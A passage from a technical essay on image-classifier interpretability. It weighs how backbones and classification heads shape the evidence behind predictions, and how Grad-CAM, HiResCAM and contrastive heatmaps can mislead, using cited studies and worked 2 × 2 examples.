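Because the head is many-to-one, two models can give the same outputs from different evidence. The difference in evidence can come entirely from the earlier layers, as in the 2 × 2 example, where models A and B had the same head but different backbones.

The heads can also account for the whole difference in evidence. Suppose a single backbone produces both patterns for the photograph, a 4 at the top left of the wheel channel and an 8 at the bottom right of the tarmac channel, so the channel averages are 1 and 2. A head with weights of 2 and 0 gets a margin of 2 from the wheel alone, while a head with weights of 0 and 1 gets the same margin from the tarmac alone. Both heads give a probability of 0.881.

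A two-part experiment could show which of these happens in trained networks. The first part would freeze a backbone, train several heads on it and compare the evidence they use on images where their outputs agree. The second would keep the head and change the backbone, which is harder because a head's weights only work with the backbone they were trained with. For example, channel 17 may respond to wheels in one network and to fur in another. Researchers therefore usually keep the head's design and training procedure, but not its weights.

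Nobody seems to have tested the effects of both the head and the earlier layers (the backbone) on classifiers with matched probabilities. Partial results suggest that the backbone matters more, because it determines which features exist and where they appear. Training the head for a different objective can still change which evidence the classifier uses.

### A different loss on the same backbone

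Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, ran the frozen-backbone half. Their ResNet-50 backbones came from ordinary supervised training, from three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures (MoCov2, BYOL and DINO) and from CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. On each frozen backbone they trained a linear layer to classify ImageNet pictures, once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with binary cross-entropy. For a picture of class $y$, the two losses are

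$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log p_y, \qquad L_{\mathrm{BCE}} = -\log \sigma(z_y) - \sum_{c \neq y} \log\,(1 - \sigma(z_c))$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Ordinary cross-entropy uses the softmax, so it ignores any amount added to all the logits. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and raising the logits of absent classes increases the loss.

To test the heatmaps, Gairola and colleagues assembled 3 × 3 mosaics of photographs from nine different classes. They explained each class's logit and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the right photograph. A heatmap that didn't depend on the class would score about 11%. They tested several explanation methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a logit and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

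| Backbone | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, binary loss | LRP score, ordinary loss | LRP score, binary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.5% | 75.6% | 9% | 32% |
| MoCov2 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 70.1% | 69.3% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 71.2% | 70.6% | 52% | 92% |

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, while the localisation score rose by 18 to 40 points. CLIP's score rose from 19% to 51%. LIME heatmaps also improved on all the backbones. The score for Grad-CAM, which is closer to spatial evidence, rose from 16% to 42% on the supervised backbone but showed no consistent gain on the self-supervised ones.

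Gairola and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about concluding that the head changed the evidence. They built two heads that differ only by a vector $\Delta w$ added to every class's weights. This shifts all the logits for a picture by the same amount, so the two heads give identical probabilities for every picture. Their LRP scores were nevertheless 65.7% and 11.9%.

The added vector cancels in any comparison between classes. Writing $A_{ij}$ for the vector of feature values at one cell, the contribution of that cell to the margin between classes $c$ and $d$ is, up to the factor $1/Z$,

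$$\big((w_c + \Delta w) - (w_d + \Delta w)\big)\cdot A_{ij} = (w_c - w_d)\cdot A_{ij}$$

So the evidence for one class over another is the same in every cell for both heads. Only the heatmaps for single logits differ, because they include a part that all the classes share. Someone who compared those heatmaps would find strong disagreement, even though the two models compute the same probabilities in the same way.

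Ordinary cross-entropy gives training no reason to remove the shared part. For one picture, the gradient for class $k$'s weights is $(p_k - t_k)\,a$, where $a$ is the pooled feature vector and $t_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Summed over the classes this is zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the class weight vectors wherever the random initialisation put it. (Gairola and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps. The average can then drift, but the loss still doesn't pull it anywhere.)

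It is unclear how much of the improvement under binary cross-entropy comes from removing this shared part and how much comes from a real change in the margins. Gairola and colleagues compare the two heads' accuracies rather than their probabilities on each image. They therefore show that heads of similar accuracy can have very different heatmaps, which is weaker than showing that equal probabilities can come from different evidence.

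They also conclude that the training of the final layer matters "much more than the pre-training scheme itself". Their results only partly support this. With ordinary cross-entropy, the three self-supervised backbones scored between 48% and 52%, so the choice among them hardly mattered. But with the supervised backbone and CLIP included, scores ranged from 9% to 52% under ordinary cross-entropy and from 32% to 92% under binary cross-entropy. Those spreads of 43 and 60 points are larger than the biggest effect of changing the loss, which was 40 points. The comparison between backbones is rough, since each model's mosaics came from the pictures it classified most confidently.

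The design of the head also mattered. Gairola and colleagues replaced the linear layer with three B-cos layers, which encourage the weights to line up with the input. On the DINO backbone, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1%, and the localisation score for another method, integrated gradients, rose from 70% to 89%. Three ordinary layers also raised accuracy, but the localisation score often fell.

### Reweighting what the backbone has learned

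Earlier work retrained the head to deliberately change which evidence a classifier uses. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses a method called deep feature reweighting, which keeps the backbone and retrains only the last layer on a small, balanced set of images. The method is based on the argument that ordinary training teaches the backbone enough about the features that define a class, even when the finished classifier relies on a background that often appears with them.

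For classifier B, which recognised bicycles by the road, a balanced set would include bicycles in kitchens and roads without bicycles. Retraining the head on this set should lower the weight on tarmac and raise the weight on wheels. On the original roadside photograph, the probability could stay near 0.9 while the CAM moved from the kerb to the wheel, which would clearly show the head changing the evidence used.

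But a head can only use what the feature maps contain. If a channel responds only when wheels and tarmac appear together, no choice of weights can separate the two. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data, retraining the last layer can improve accuracy for the group of pictures on which a classifier does worst, but the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

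### Ten heads on each of six backbones

The authenticity study by Re Depaolini and Hasson comes closest to covering both halves of the experiment. Its six frozen backbones were VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, EfficientNet-B3 and Barlow Twins, a ResNet-50 trained without labels. Twenty-five people had rated the AI-generated images for authenticity, and Re Depaolini and Hasson kept 1,367 of the images after dropping those meant to look unrealistic. The head was a small network with one or two hidden layers that returned a single rating from 0 to 100.

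They trained ten heads on each backbone, each with new random starting weights and a new 70/20/10 split of the images into training, validation and test sets. Before drawing the heatmaps, they pruned each of the 60 models separately, removing feature maps from one late convolutional layer as long as this improved predictions on the images they wanted to explain. The share removed ranged from about 8% for EfficientNet-B3 and ResNet-152 to 41% for DenseNet-161.

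The table shows how similar the ten heads on each backbone were, averaged over all pairs. Overlap compares the top 25% of pixels in each map, and unrelated maps would score about 0.14.

| Backbone | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation of predictions between heads | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM overlap | LIME correlation | LIME overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
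| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

On four of the six backbones, a newly trained head gave almost exactly the same Grad-CAM map. The maps for DenseNet-161 and EfficientNet-B3 were less stable, especially in the most important regions, where the overlap of the top 5% of pixels was 0.41 and 0.46, compared with 0.77 or more for the other backbones. Similar predictions didn't guarantee similar maps between heads. The DenseNet-161 heads agreed in their predictions about as much as the ResNet-152 heads did (0.90 and 0.91), but their Grad-CAM maps correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.99 for ResNet-152.

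The new heads on the VGG networks took in 4,096 features, which implies that VGG's own hidden fully connected layers stayed frozen along with the convolutional ones. Much of what counts here as the classification head therefore never changed, which probably partly explains the 0.99 figure.

Changing the backbone affected the heatmaps more than changing the head did. For each image, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each backbone's ten heatmaps and compared the averages between backbones. The Grad-CAM correlations were low to moderate, well below those between heads on one backbone, and the two VGG networks differed most from the rest. LIME gave low correlations overall. A third method, which hides square patches around each pixel and records how the predicted rating changes, gave correlations near zero on average, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. Correlations varied a lot between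 images, and for some images the patch-hiding maps correlated above 0.5.

The averaging removes much of the variation between heads, so most of the remaining disagreement must come from the backbones or from how the explanation methods respond to them. Models with different backbones also relied on different cues, despite much the same training. People's ratings of authenticity correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of image quality, so a model can predict authenticity fairly well by tracking quality. With quality held constant, the VGG predictions had almost no remaining correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while predictions from the other four backbones had correlations between 0.15 and 0.24.

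The study doesn't settle the matter for classifiers. Its output is a rating, so there is no softmax, no competing class and no saturation near 1. The division of the images and the pruning varied along with the starting weights, so any of the three could have made the DenseNet heads disagree. (Where the heads agreed, they did so despite all three.)

Two models can also perform similarly well while giving different outputs. The predictions of Barlow Twins and DenseNet-161 correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 and 0.63, but with those values, their correlation with each other could in principle be as low as −0.22. Some of the disagreement between their heatmaps may therefore accompany disagreement between their predicted ratings.

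Together with the results of Gairola and colleagues, these figures suggest that a head usually relies on much the same features when it is retrained with the same objective. Changing the objective can lead it to rely on different ones.

### Differences that disappear before the head

A backbone can also discard information, and no head can then recover it. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the layer where this happens. They chose a stage of a network, recorded its activations for a photograph, and then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage, calling the result a model metamer. In a feedforward network, a difference that disappears at one stage can't reappear later, so the metamer gets the same label as the photograph.

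People then tried to sort the metamers of 400 photographs into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from early stages, which looked much like the originals. For all ten standard networks in the main experiments, they recognised fewer metamers from later stages and were near chance on those from the last stages. Many of the late metamers looked like noise.

Feather and colleagues matched every value at every position in a convolutional layer. A metamer from the last convolutional layer therefore has nearly the same final grid as the photograph, and nearly the same CAM map for every class. This means the convolutional layers have removed whatever distinguishes the two pictures before pooling begins. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* reports that other networks' recognition of metamers fell sharply at layer 4, the last block of convolutions in a ResNet-50.

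Networks don't seem to need a classification objective to produce similar outputs from different internal evidence. Feather and colleagues repeated the experiment with four self-supervised networks, which are trained without class labels or a classification head. Metamers from these networks' late layers were about as hard to recognise as those from the supervised networks.

Other networks also generally failed to recognise the late metamers of a standard ResNet-50, so some of what a backbone ignores is specific to that backbone. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Late metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but images optimised to match several networks at once could look natural. If each backbone ignores different things, two backbones could well use different evidence from the same photograph. Metamers don't show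 this directly, because they compare two pictures in one network.

However, images that a network treats alike need not look like noise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* searches for images that change a layer's activations as much as possible while keeping a chosen unit active, whereas metamers match the layer's activations. For late layers of standard networks, the search found images that were further from the original photograph than metamers were, yet much easier for other networks to recognise. The difference is still present at the chosen layer in these images, so the later steps discard it.

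### Different pictures with identical logits

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) presents a more striking set of pictures. They show quite different things, yet one network's probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes were exactly the same from picture to picture. The earlier layers of this network lose no information, so the result isn't evidence that information is lost there.

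Like i-RevNet, the network is invertible up to its last step. A thousand of its final numbers serve as logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits from one picture with the ignored numbers from another and ran the combination backwards through the network. The resulting image looked like the second picture but had the logits of the first. The network loses information only at the last step, when the classifier discards everything but the logits. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's 30.4%, so its accuracy is fairly ordinary.

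A search that approximately matched the logits gave a similar result with a ResNet-152. That network isn't designed to be invertible, and matching only the logits doesn't show at which layer the difference between the pictures disappeared.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective. Cross-entropy rewards logits that predict the label, and once a few features do this well, there is no further reward for including others. To test this, they added a single pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, whose position revealed the digit. Their invertible network classified every training picture correctly but misclassified 57% of the test pictures when the pixel was missing. When they trained the same architecture with an added penalty for leaving information about the class in the numbers that the final step ignores, the error fell to 35%. The final step ignored just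 as many numbers as before, but training had changed what they contained.

Training for robustness doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), classifiers trained to withstand small malicious changes were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to small changes that alter the true class but not the output. Feather and colleagues found that such training made metamers easier to recognise. The two results are compatible because the malicious changes stay close to the original picture, while metamers start from noise.

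### What happens to the pooled features

Ordinary training adjusts the backbone and the head together, and with long training they tend towards a common pattern. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks on seven datasets, continuing well after the networks classified nearly all the training pictures correctly. The features entering the last linear layer (the pooled averages in a ResNet) became nearly identical for all training pictures of a class. Measured from the overall mean, the class averages spread out as evenly as possible, with equal lengths and equal angles between them, the cosine of that angle approaching $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes. The weight vectors of the linear layer lined up with the class averages.

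At the limit, a single number determines the output. Let $r$ be the length of the class averages and $s$ the length of the weight vectors. Leaving aside any amount that all the logits share, a training picture of class $c$ has a logit of $sr$ for its own class and $-sr/(C-1)$ for every other class. The margin and the probability are then

$$m = sr\,\frac{C}{C-1}, \qquad p_c = \frac{1}{1 + (C-1)\,e^{-m}}$$

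With ten classes and a margin of 10, the correct class's probability is 0.9996. Two fully collapsed networks with the same margin would produce identical probabilities for each training picture, even if their evidence came from different parts of it. Collapse fixes each feature map's average but not the 49 values that produce it, so the maps can still differ between pictures and between networks.

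Collapse would also mean that any difference in two networks' spatial evidence has to come mainly from their feature maps, because the heads of collapsed networks have the same shape apart from rotation and scale.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed neural collapse on its training images but not on test images. Collapse is also a matter of degree, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out, and it begins before the training error reaches zero. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), researchers have linked its occurrence to network size, the loss and the course of the optimisation. Across ordinary test photographs of the same class, the pooled features still vary, and the head's weights can favour some features over others.

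Neural collapse suggests a way to run the missing half of the experiment. Since long training moves the last layer's weights towards a known shape anyway, one could set them to that shape from the start, freeze them, and train several backbones underneath from different random starting points. This would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. If the CAM maps still differed on test photographs with equal probabilities, the differences could only come from the backbones, because the head would be the same in every model.

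## If two heatmaps differ, has the evidence really changed?

If a classifier's head consists of pooling and one linear layer, a CAM map is the spatial evidence for a logit. Most published comparisons instead use Grad-CAM or LIME, sometimes on other kinds of head, and usually rescale each map first. These heatmaps measure the evidence with some error, so comparing them can wrongly suggest that two models use the same evidence or different evidence.

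### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of the logit's gradients over all cells. A head that flattens the grid can use the same feature differently in different places, and a single average doesn't show those differences.

Grad-CAM can make two cells look equally important even when one of them counts against the class. For example, a 2 × 2 grid with one channel might have a 4 in the top left, a 4 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. The head flattens the grid and applies one linear layer, with a weight of 1 for the top left, −0.5 for the bottom right and 0 for the other two cells. The top left adds 4 to the logit and the bottom right subtracts 2. Grad-CAM weights the channel by its average gradient, (1 − 0.5)/4 = 0.125, so both cells get a value of 0.5 in the heatmap. If the bottom-right weight were −1.5, the average would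 be negative and Grad-CAM's final ReLU would leave the heatmap blank, even though the top left would still add 4 to the logit.

HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin proposed, skips the averaging. It multiplies each value in a feature map by the gradient at the same location, then adds up the channels:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the example this gives 4 and −2, which are the true contributions. It also gives the true contributions for any head that flattens the grid and has one linear layer. The gradient for each value is then its weight, so the value times its gradient is exactly what that value adds to the logit.

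When pooling comes before the linear layer, the two methods coincide. The logit is then a weighted sum of averages, so every gradient in map $k$ equals $w^c_k/Z$. Averaging equal numbers changes nothing, and Grad-CAM's weight $\alpha^c_k$ is also $w^c_k/Z$. Therefore

$$\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \;=\; \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

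The left side is Grad-CAM before its ReLU, the right side is HiResCAM, and the middle is the CAM map divided by $Z$. Averaging the gradients therefore causes no error on a ResNet, as long as the map comes from the grid that feeds the pooling. Neither method is guaranteed to be exact on VGG-16, because it has three fully connected layers. Comparing Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 therefore means comparing an exact measurement with an approximate one.

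Draelos and Carin measured how far Grad-CAM maps differ from the true contributions when the averaging does matter. They built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with a single fully connected layer and no pooling, and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. The mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. These distances have no natural unit, so it is hard to say how serious they are.

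Grad-CAM's maps often looked better than HiResCAM's, despite being less exact. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet variant without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map as the more focused one in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. Draelos and Carin argue against grading an explanation by its overlap with the object, because if a model recognises trains by their tracks, its heatmap should highlight the tracks. The same objection applies to the localisation scores in much of this literature, which can rise without the maps becoming more faithful.

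In one medical example, a model detected abnormalities in chest CT scans. For findings in the lungs, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall as the evidence, while HiResCAM marked the lungs for the same model and scans. A reader with only the Grad-CAM maps could easily have concluded that the model relied on the wrong organ.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested heatmaps on a network whose output could not depend on a known part of the image. They removed the last max-pooling step from VGG-16, which left a final grid of 14 × 14 cells. They then fixed at zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows of the grid to the first fully connected layer, and trained the network on ImageNet. Cells higher up still depend on pixels some way below them, so fewer pixel rows were cut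 off than the nine grid rows might suggest. Tracing the connections back to the input showed that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output.

The masked network was still a reasonable classifier. The correct class was among its five most probable for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask.

The test pictures had one object in the usable part and another in the unusable part. One set stacked two ImageNet photographs of the same class, and a generative model produced the other. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau's *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version of the paper, gives the strength of each method's heatmap in the unusable zone as a percentage of its strength overall:

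| Method | Stacked photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Strength here means the square root of the sum of squared values, so Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's summed squares lay in the zone, not that 22.7% of its brightness did. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49, the square root of 0.24 times 100. Grad-CAM did much better than that, but the correct score was zero, which only HiResCAM achieved.

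Every method in the table except HiResCAM multiplies each feature map by a single weight. If a channel responds to dogs and the network uses it in the top rows, its weight is positive, so the heatmap also highlights a dog in the bottom rows. HiResCAM scores zero because the gradients in the bottom rows are exactly zero. HiResCAM's heatmap still isn't guaranteed to be exact in the other rows, because this network has several fully connected layers.

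Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, one max-pooling layer and one linear layer, whose weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image patch under a cell is not completely black, even in the lower half, which the network cannot use. This is partly because random weights make the value before the ReLU as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU removes the negative values, which makes the average positive. The proof covers only networks at the start of training, so the experiment on a trained network matters too.

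This error can also hide a real difference between models. Suppose we compare the masked network with an unmasked twin on a picture with one bicycle at the top and another at the bottom. The twin may use both bicycles, while the masked network can use only the upper one. Grad-CAM could still highlight both bicycles for both networks.

### Shifts that the softmax cancels

Choosing a head with pooling and one linear layer removes the averaging error, but another problem remains. As Gairola and colleagues' pair of heads showed, adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weights can change a heatmap without changing any probability. The new CAM map is

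$$M'_c(i,j) = M_c(i,j) + \sum_k v_k A^k_{ij}$$

For a small example, let channel one have a 4 in the top left of a 2 × 2 grid and channel two a 4 in the bottom right. Both averages are 1. The class "bicycle" has weights (2, 1), "not bicycle" has (0, 0), and there are no biases. The logits are 3 and 0, and the probability of "bicycle" is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 0.953. Now add (0, 3) to both classes, which gives weights of (2, 4) and (0, 3). The logits become 6 and 3, and the probability is still 0.953. The evidence for "bicycle", before and after, is

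$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap's peak has moved from the top left to the bottom right, but the choice between the two classes has not changed for any picture.

A shift can also remove a region from the heatmap. Adding (−3, 0) to the original weights gives (−1, 1) and (−3, 0). The logits become 0 and −3, but the probability is still 0.953. The top left's value is now −1, so the usual ReLU removes it and leaves only the bottom right. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) calls this effect sign collapse and the change in brightness an additive logit shift.

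Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove more generally that adding the same grid of numbers to every class's HiResCAM map leaves the probabilities unchanged, whatever the grid. A change of weights can produce only grids that are weighted sums of the photograph's feature maps. With 2,048 feature maps and 49 cells, that probably allows almost any grid for a single photograph. But the same change of weights also determines the grid added for every other photograph, so nobody could choose each map in a whole test set independently.

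Gradient-based saliency maps can have the same problem as CAM. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two models can output the same probabilities around a given input but have very different logit gradients, and therefore very different saliency maps. The gradients of their probabilities would be the same.

### Mapping the difference between classes

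The most direct remedy is to map the logit margin. In the example, subtracting the "not bicycle" map from the "bicycle" map gives 2 in the top left and 1 in the bottom right, both before and after the shift. These values add up to the margin, 3.

ContrastiveCAM, Setpal and Liu's method, does this with HiResCAM maps. For a class $c$ and a rival $d$,

$$D_{cd}(i,j) = H_c(i,j) - H_d(i,j), \qquad p_c = \frac{1}{\sum_d \exp\left(-\sum_{i,j} D_{cd}(i,j)\right)}$$

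The second formula applies to a linear head without biases. It shows that the difference maps for a class contain everything needed to compute its probability, which a map of one logit does not. (A two-class network with a single logit and a sigmoid doesn't have the problem, because its one logit is already the margin.)

DiffGradCAM, from Piland and colleagues, applies Grad-CAM to the class's logit minus a summary of all the other logits, which can be their mean, their maximum or a smooth compromise between the two. With pooling and one linear layer, the mean version equals the average of the ContrastiveCAM maps, apart from scale and the final ReLU. On a flattened head, it still has Grad-CAM's averaging error.

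Using the probability instead of the logit also removes the shift. Cai proves that, before the ReLU, a Grad-CAM map computed from the probability is a weighted sum of difference maps:

$$E^{\text{post}}_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \,(E_c - E_k)$$

The classes with the highest probabilities count most. But the whole map shrinks as $p_c$ approaches 1, because all the other probabilities approach 0. In the example, the map is scaled by 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, a factor that a margin map doesn't have. Rescaling for display would undo the shrinking, but for a picture like Cai's axolotl, the map's values are almost 0 before rescaling.

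Shifts appear to have little effect on heatmaps in four standard pretrained networks. Piland and colleagues compared DiffGradCAM with Grad-CAM on these networks using 5,000 ImageNet pictures, after rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1. With the mean as the summary, the average squared difference between the maps was below 0.001 on all four. Subtracting the mean removes the part that the classes share, so that part must have been small in these networks. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, is a likely reason, because it can shrink the average of the class weight vectors without raising the loss. Gairola and colleagues constructed their pair of heads to show the effect, so their result doesn't mean that ordinary classifiers have a shared part that large.

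The choice of rival class mattered more. On ResNet-50, the version that subtracts the largest other logit differed from Grad-CAM by a mean squared difference of 0.086, or about 0.3 for a typical pixel on the 0-to-1 scale. This needn't mean either map is wrong, because the features that separate a bicycle from a motorbike differ from those that separate it from the average of 999 other classes. But two models' difference maps are comparable only if they use the same rival, and the strongest rival may be a different class in each model. Computing time is not an obstacle, since a DiffGradCAM map took about 50 milliseconds and a Grad-CAM map took 52.

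Setpal and Liu used ContrastiveCAM in training, penalising the contributions of background cells. Their results also suggest that the maps reflect evidence the classifier really uses. In one of their datasets, of waterbirds and landbirds, every training photograph shows the bird in its usual habitat. After ordinary fine-tuning of a ResNet-50, the background accounted for 46% of the difference map's absolute values, and accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat was 42%. With the penalty, the background's share fell to 13% and the accuracy rose to 73%. The lower share alone would prove little, because the training penalised it directly, but the accuracy is a separate test on photographs where the background really did change.

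The penalty lowered accuracy on birds in their usual habitat from 98.7% to 94.4%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.8% with replaced backgrounds but fell from 82.9% to 81.9% on ordinary pictures. The method also needs an outline of the object in every training picture. The bird results don't show that difference maps are better than HiResCAM maps, because Setpal and Liu treat the two as equivalent in that two-class task.

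### A separate sigmoid branch

Oh and Noh's remedy adds a copy of the classification head to the network. They freeze the backbone and the original head, then train the copy to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class. The copy's outputs go through sigmoids, so adding the same constant to every logit would change them. The original head still chooses the class, but they produce the heatmap from the copy after removing all its negative weights.

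The gains were uneven. One measure was the share of ImageNet pictures in which the network named the right class and a box drawn from the heatmap overlapped the object well enough. This share rose from 37.0% to 44.7% with Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and from 47.7% to 49.4% with CAM on ResNet-50, but fell from 41.1% to 40.3% with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50.

At least for CAM, the gains depended on discarding the negative weights. When Oh and Noh kept them, CAM on ResNet-50 scored 39.8%, well below the 47.7% it had achieved without the new branch. Dropping these weights is sensible for outlining objects, but a map meant to show what the class score depends on should include the evidence against the class.

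They also multiplied each photograph by its heatmap and measured how far the class's probability dropped. The average drop for CAM on ResNet-50 shrank from 44% to 14% on a set of bird photographs and from 49% to 4% on a set of car photographs. For CAM on VGG-16, it worsened from 31% to 44% on the car photographs. This measure favours broad heatmaps. A heatmap with the value 1 everywhere explains nothing, but it would get a perfect score of zero because it leaves the photograph unchanged.

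The extra branch increased training time by 5% to 21%, the time per picture by 14% to 19% and the number of parameters by 4% to 8%. A more serious problem when comparing models is that the heatmap describes the newly trained branch, while the original head makes the prediction. Two classifiers could have the same original head and different sigmoid branches, or the reverse. Difference maps avoid this problem because they use the classifier's existing weights.

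Removing shifts does not guarantee that a heatmap highlights the regions that matter. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, studied a related problem in networks that predict directions, where a fixed final step keeps the output vector's direction and discards its length. On artificial pictures in which one half affected only the length, a standard heatmap put up to 72% of its total on that irrelevant half. They note that classification has the same underlying issue.

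They then tested heatmaps on photographs by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the predicted orientation of an object turned. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by maps that followed every possible change in the prediction turned it 14.1° further, on average, than using the standard maps. Maps that ignored the discarded part but reduced the prediction to a single number recovered almost none of this gain, with a turn 13.8° smaller than that from the best maps.

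### Heatmaps that agree when the evidence differs

All these errors can also make heatmaps look alike. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested whether heatmaps depend on the class they are supposed to explain. For each network, they sampled 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures and kept the ones it classified correctly. They made one map for each picture's most probable class and another for its second most probable, then measured what share of the top 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. Unrelated maps would share about 5% of those pixels, but they tested only whether the median overlap was significantly below 50%, a far more lenient standard.

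The table shows where it was. For DenseNet-201 they tried two layers.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| LayerCAM | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Ablation-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Score-CAM | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
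| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A "no" means only that the test could not show that the overlap was below half, so the maps may still differ. The test mostly compares the maps' peaks, because the top 5% of pixels covers only about two and a half cells of a 7 × 7 grid.

Williamson and colleagues see the overlap as a failure of the methods. That is only partly right for a ResNet, where a Grad-CAM map from the grid that feeds the pooling is the exact evidence for its logit, apart from the ReLU. If the two leading classes are two breeds of terrier, the same face may well support both logits, and an accurate map of each will peak on the face. The difference between the maps shows what distinguishes the breeds.

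The DenseNet results depend heavily on the choice of layer. Each layer in a DenseNet appends its output to the outputs of earlier layers, so the last convolution supplies only a small part of what reaches the head, while the final normalisation layer covers all of it. Most methods passed the test at the last convolution but failed it at the normalisation layer, so the class-specific maps they produced at the convolution left out most of the evidence.

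Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, starts from the three classes that the model most often confuses with the target. It averages their gradients and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. This requires extra gradients and a table of the model's past confusions. CASE's maps were more specific to the class, but they weren't generally better at finding influential pixels. On ResNet-50, deleting the top 5% of pixels lowered the class's probability by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that could be due to chance. On VGG-19, LayerCAM and Score-CAM found pixels with significantly larger effects than CASE did.

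The softmax shift also changes CASE heatmaps. In the 2 × 2 example, the rival class has weights of (0, 0), so CASE removes nothing and the map shows 2 and 1. Adding (0, 3) to both classes' weights gives the target (2, 4) and the rival (0, 3). Removing the rival's direction from the target's weights then leaves (2, 0), so the bottom right disappears from the map even though every probability is unchanged.

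Evidence that all classes share can also make two different models look alike. Keep the same 2 × 2 features, and let model A have weights of (13, 10) for "bicycle" and (10, 10) for "not bicycle". Model B has (10, 13) and (10, 10). Both have a margin of 3 and a probability of 0.953. Their heatmaps for "bicycle" are

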